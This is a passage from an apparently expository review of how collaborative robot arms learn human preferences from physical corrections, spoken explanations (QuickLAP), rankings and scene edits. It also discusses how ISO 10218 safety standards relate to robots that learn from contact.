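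Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023) found the same effect when they combined the results of 56 papers in *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators*. Haptic feedback reduced the average force by 0.83 standard deviations and the peak force by 0.69.

These trials support the general idea more than any particular design for a learning robot. A person pushing a robot arm already feels the arm, whereas the surgical participants without feedback could feel very little. The trials also measured whether people used less force, not whether they used the amount they intended. A gentler push can be harder to interpret, because any unintended drag makes up a larger share of it.

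Designers can also make the arm resist changes that people are unlikely to want. In Lippi and colleagues' experiments, the controller kept mugs and bottles within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of a set orientation, whatever the person did to the arm. This would limit how far an off-centre push could tilt them, and so what the robot could wrongly learn about tilt. But a person who wanted more tilt couldn't show it by pushing.

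A push may also mean that the robot is holding its path too firmly or too loosely. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Force control* (Lander, 2021) presents a method that sorts corrections into three types, each with its own rules for changing the path and the stiffness. The method outperformed those Lander compared it with, but he tested it only in simulation.

### Telling people what the robot has learned

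Participants in Bajcsy and colleagues' study found the learning robot no easier to anticipate than one that only sprang back after a push. One likely reason is that the learning robot changed its plan without telling them what it had concluded. In the earlier example, a push raised the weight on closeness to the table by 0.20 and the weight on tilt by 0.05. The robot could report both changes by saying, "I'll carry it lower and slightly tilted." If the person rejected the tilt, the robot could subtract 0.05 from that weight and keep the increase in the weight on closeness to the table.

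To undo a change like this, the robot needs a record of what each push changed. With the directional method of Jin and colleagues, it would also have to restore the weights that a mistaken push ruled out. Otherwise, the person could identify the mistake but not correct it.

The robot could also show the person its new path on a screen or on its arm. *Mirror Skin* (2025) explores a related idea, a display on a robot's skin that shows where the robot intends to touch someone. A display doesn't interrupt the task as speech does, but people have to look at it and understand it.

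There is little direct evidence on whether such replies reduce unintended learning. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) comes closest, with a test of robots that ask people to rank motions. A robot learned from one demonstration and ten rankings by each of 500 simulated people. The robot's regret was lower when it chose the motions it expected to learn most from than when it chose them at random. Even random choices led to lower regret than the demonstration alone.

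The same experiment shows how questions can mislead a robot. An earlier method that learns weights for known features did better than Mehta and Losey's when it had all three relevant features. But with one feature missing, it got worse as it received more answers, because it interpreted them using only the two features it had. If the robot also said why it thought the person preferred one of the motions, the person would have a chance to object.

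If the robot doesn't know a person's offset, it learns almost nothing new from repeated pushes. It can learn more by asking the person to rank two motions, because the offset doesn't affect a spoken answer, but the person needs time to watch both motions and respond.

Changing the robot's behaviour less often may also help. Xu and colleagues compared training a robot once on 50 corrected attempts with training it on 20 and then updating it three times, after every ten more. With repeated updates, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final robot always failed to flip the book, while the robot trained once always succeeded. They were training a neural network, which can forget what it learned earlier as it learns new things, so updates to a few preference weights may not cause the same problem. Still, a robot that waits for a pause in the work before changing its behaviour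 gives the person a chance to check the changes.

### Combining speech with pushes

People can also explain a push while they make it. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, use a language model to interpret what a person says during a correction. The model identifies which features the words refer to, suggests a change to each weight and estimates its confidence. For each feature, the change is a weighted average:

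$$\Delta\theta = (1 - w)\,\Delta\theta_{\text{push}} + w\,\Delta\theta_{\text{words}}$$

Here $w$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the model's confidence. The robot also learns much less from the push about features the words don't refer to. Suppose the person who tilted the cup by accident also says, "Keep it lower." The language model suggests raising the weight on closeness to the table by 0.30, and $w$ is 0.5.

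| Feature | Change from the push alone | Change suggested by the words | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Cup tilt | +0.05 | None | Almost none |

Speech reduces the unintended learning here without requiring muscle measurements. But it doesn't remove errors in the size of the push, and the robot must also rely on the language model's estimate of how much change "lower" implies.

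In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a robot arm by speaking and moving a small hand controller, and the robot learned better than from the physical corrections alone. In the main study, the researchers showed 15 non-experts how a simulated car should drive, and the participants then corrected it with a steering wheel while speaking. They rated three versions on seven-point scales, where higher was better. The "speech" version used only the change the language model suggested, although the model also received information about the steering correction.

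| Measure | Steering only | Speech | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Collaborative | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Error in what the car learned | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

QuickLAP had a significantly lower error than either alternative. Its error was 21% lower than with steering alone, a much smaller reduction than the 56% found in a similar comparison on the simulated arm task. The simulated people's words closely matched the robot's features, whereas real participants said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond directly to any feature. QuickLAP was also significantly more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

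Speech and movement can also contradict each other. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the method's weighting kept the car from learning the wrong lesson. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone but no coin. These cases are encouraging, but neither study involved pushing a robot arm directly, so they don't show how well speech compensates for a tense arm or a push in the wrong direction.

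Processing the speech took roughly 3 to 6 seconds, during which an arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 30 to 60 cm. Abi Nader and colleagues report about one second to record the words, one to two seconds to transcribe them and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each of two calls to a language model. They expect that smaller models and transcription on the device could cut the delay to less than a second. Until then, a robot could yield to the push immediately and wait for the words before changing its weights. Talking may also be impractical in a noisy workshop or when one person supervises several robots.

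### Moving objects and mixing types of feedback

With the scene-editing method of Ngui and colleagues, people put no force on the arm because they move virtual objects instead of the robot. They can also change an object's properties, for example by replacing an empty cup with a full one. In a related test, the robot was supposed to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave their learning programs examples of the robot moving away from the laptop with an open cup and an equal number that showed no preference with a closed one. An older program that had no information about the cup learned the same rule for both. The two programs that learned relations between objects without being given them had almost no error with the closed cup, although they had learned to avoid too wide an area in the earlier laptop test.

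Scene edits, such as moving a laptop away from the robot's path, might eventually show how strong a preference is. If the person stops as soon as the robot's motion becomes acceptable, the laptop's final distance from the path is the closest they will let the robot pass. An error in placing the laptop would still affect the estimate, but the force used to move it wouldn't. Ngui and colleagues have not yet learned preference weights from such edits, but they plan to. They also plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene, which will help show whether the extra work is worthwhile.

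Mehta and Losey combined demonstrations, corrections and rankings of the robot's motions. Their method learns to score the motions a person showed or preferred above slightly altered versions of them, so it doesn't need a list of features. In their study, three groups of five people each taught a Franka arm one task: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Each person gave six pieces of feedback to each of four learning methods. Mehta and Losey's method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings.

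The combined method had less regret than two of the three alternatives on every task, and less than all three on the task of keeping away from the person. Participants also rated it as the best learner. However, they didn't find it significantly easier to give feedback to, and they didn't significantly prefer it to the simplest alternative, which copied their demonstrations. Two alternatives took more than 15 minutes to teach, while the combined method took about ten, and this difference may have affected the ratings.

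Because the four methods also learned in different ways, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mixing types of feedback. A simulation tested this more directly by giving the same learning method six pieces of feedback in different combinations. Using all three types worked better than any one or two. When only one type was used, corrections worked best, probably because the robot updated after each one and the simulated person could respond to its latest mistake.

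These simulated people didn't have muscles that drifted or pulled to one side. With real people, mixing types of feedback may help more, because a constant error in someone's pushes doesn't affect their rankings. But the errors in the three types aren't completely independent. If a person demonstrates a motion by guiding the arm and then corrects it with the same hand, both the demonstration and the correction can contain the same pull towards the body.

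### What workplace safety standards cover

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for companies that install robots in a workplace. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, Part 2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, which used to cover collaborative robots separately.

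ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers three capabilities for collaborative work: hand-guided control, in which a person leads the robot by hand; monitoring the robot's speed and its distance from people; and limiting its power and force. Other clauses cover speed limits, stopping, restrictions on movement, and enabling functions, which let the robot move only while the operator gives permission, usually by holding a switch. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists similar topics for complete installations.

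BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) lists its clause on contact between people and the robot's moving parts under risk assessment. None of the clause headings in Part 1 mentions learning from contact. Judging by these headings, the standard covers whether contact could injure someone, not whether the robot interprets it correctly, so a robot could meet the standard and still learn the wrong preference from a push.

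A wrong preference can also become a safety problem. A robot that had learned from a slight, repeated pull towards the user's body would pass closer to people than it did when the installer assessed the risks. Limits on where and how fast the robot can move would contain the danger as long as learning couldn't change them. They wouldn't correct the preference, so the robot might keep moving as close to the person as the limits allowed.

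An enabling switch could also help with learning. If the robot updated its weights only while someone held the switch, most accidental bumps would have no effect, as with the key on Xu and colleagues' handle. But a person holding the switch may still drag on the robot's arm without meaning to, and a firm grip makes their own arm slightly stiffer.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person from its scope, so Part 2 wouldn't cover a robot arm that helps a patient drink, even though the patient might correct it.
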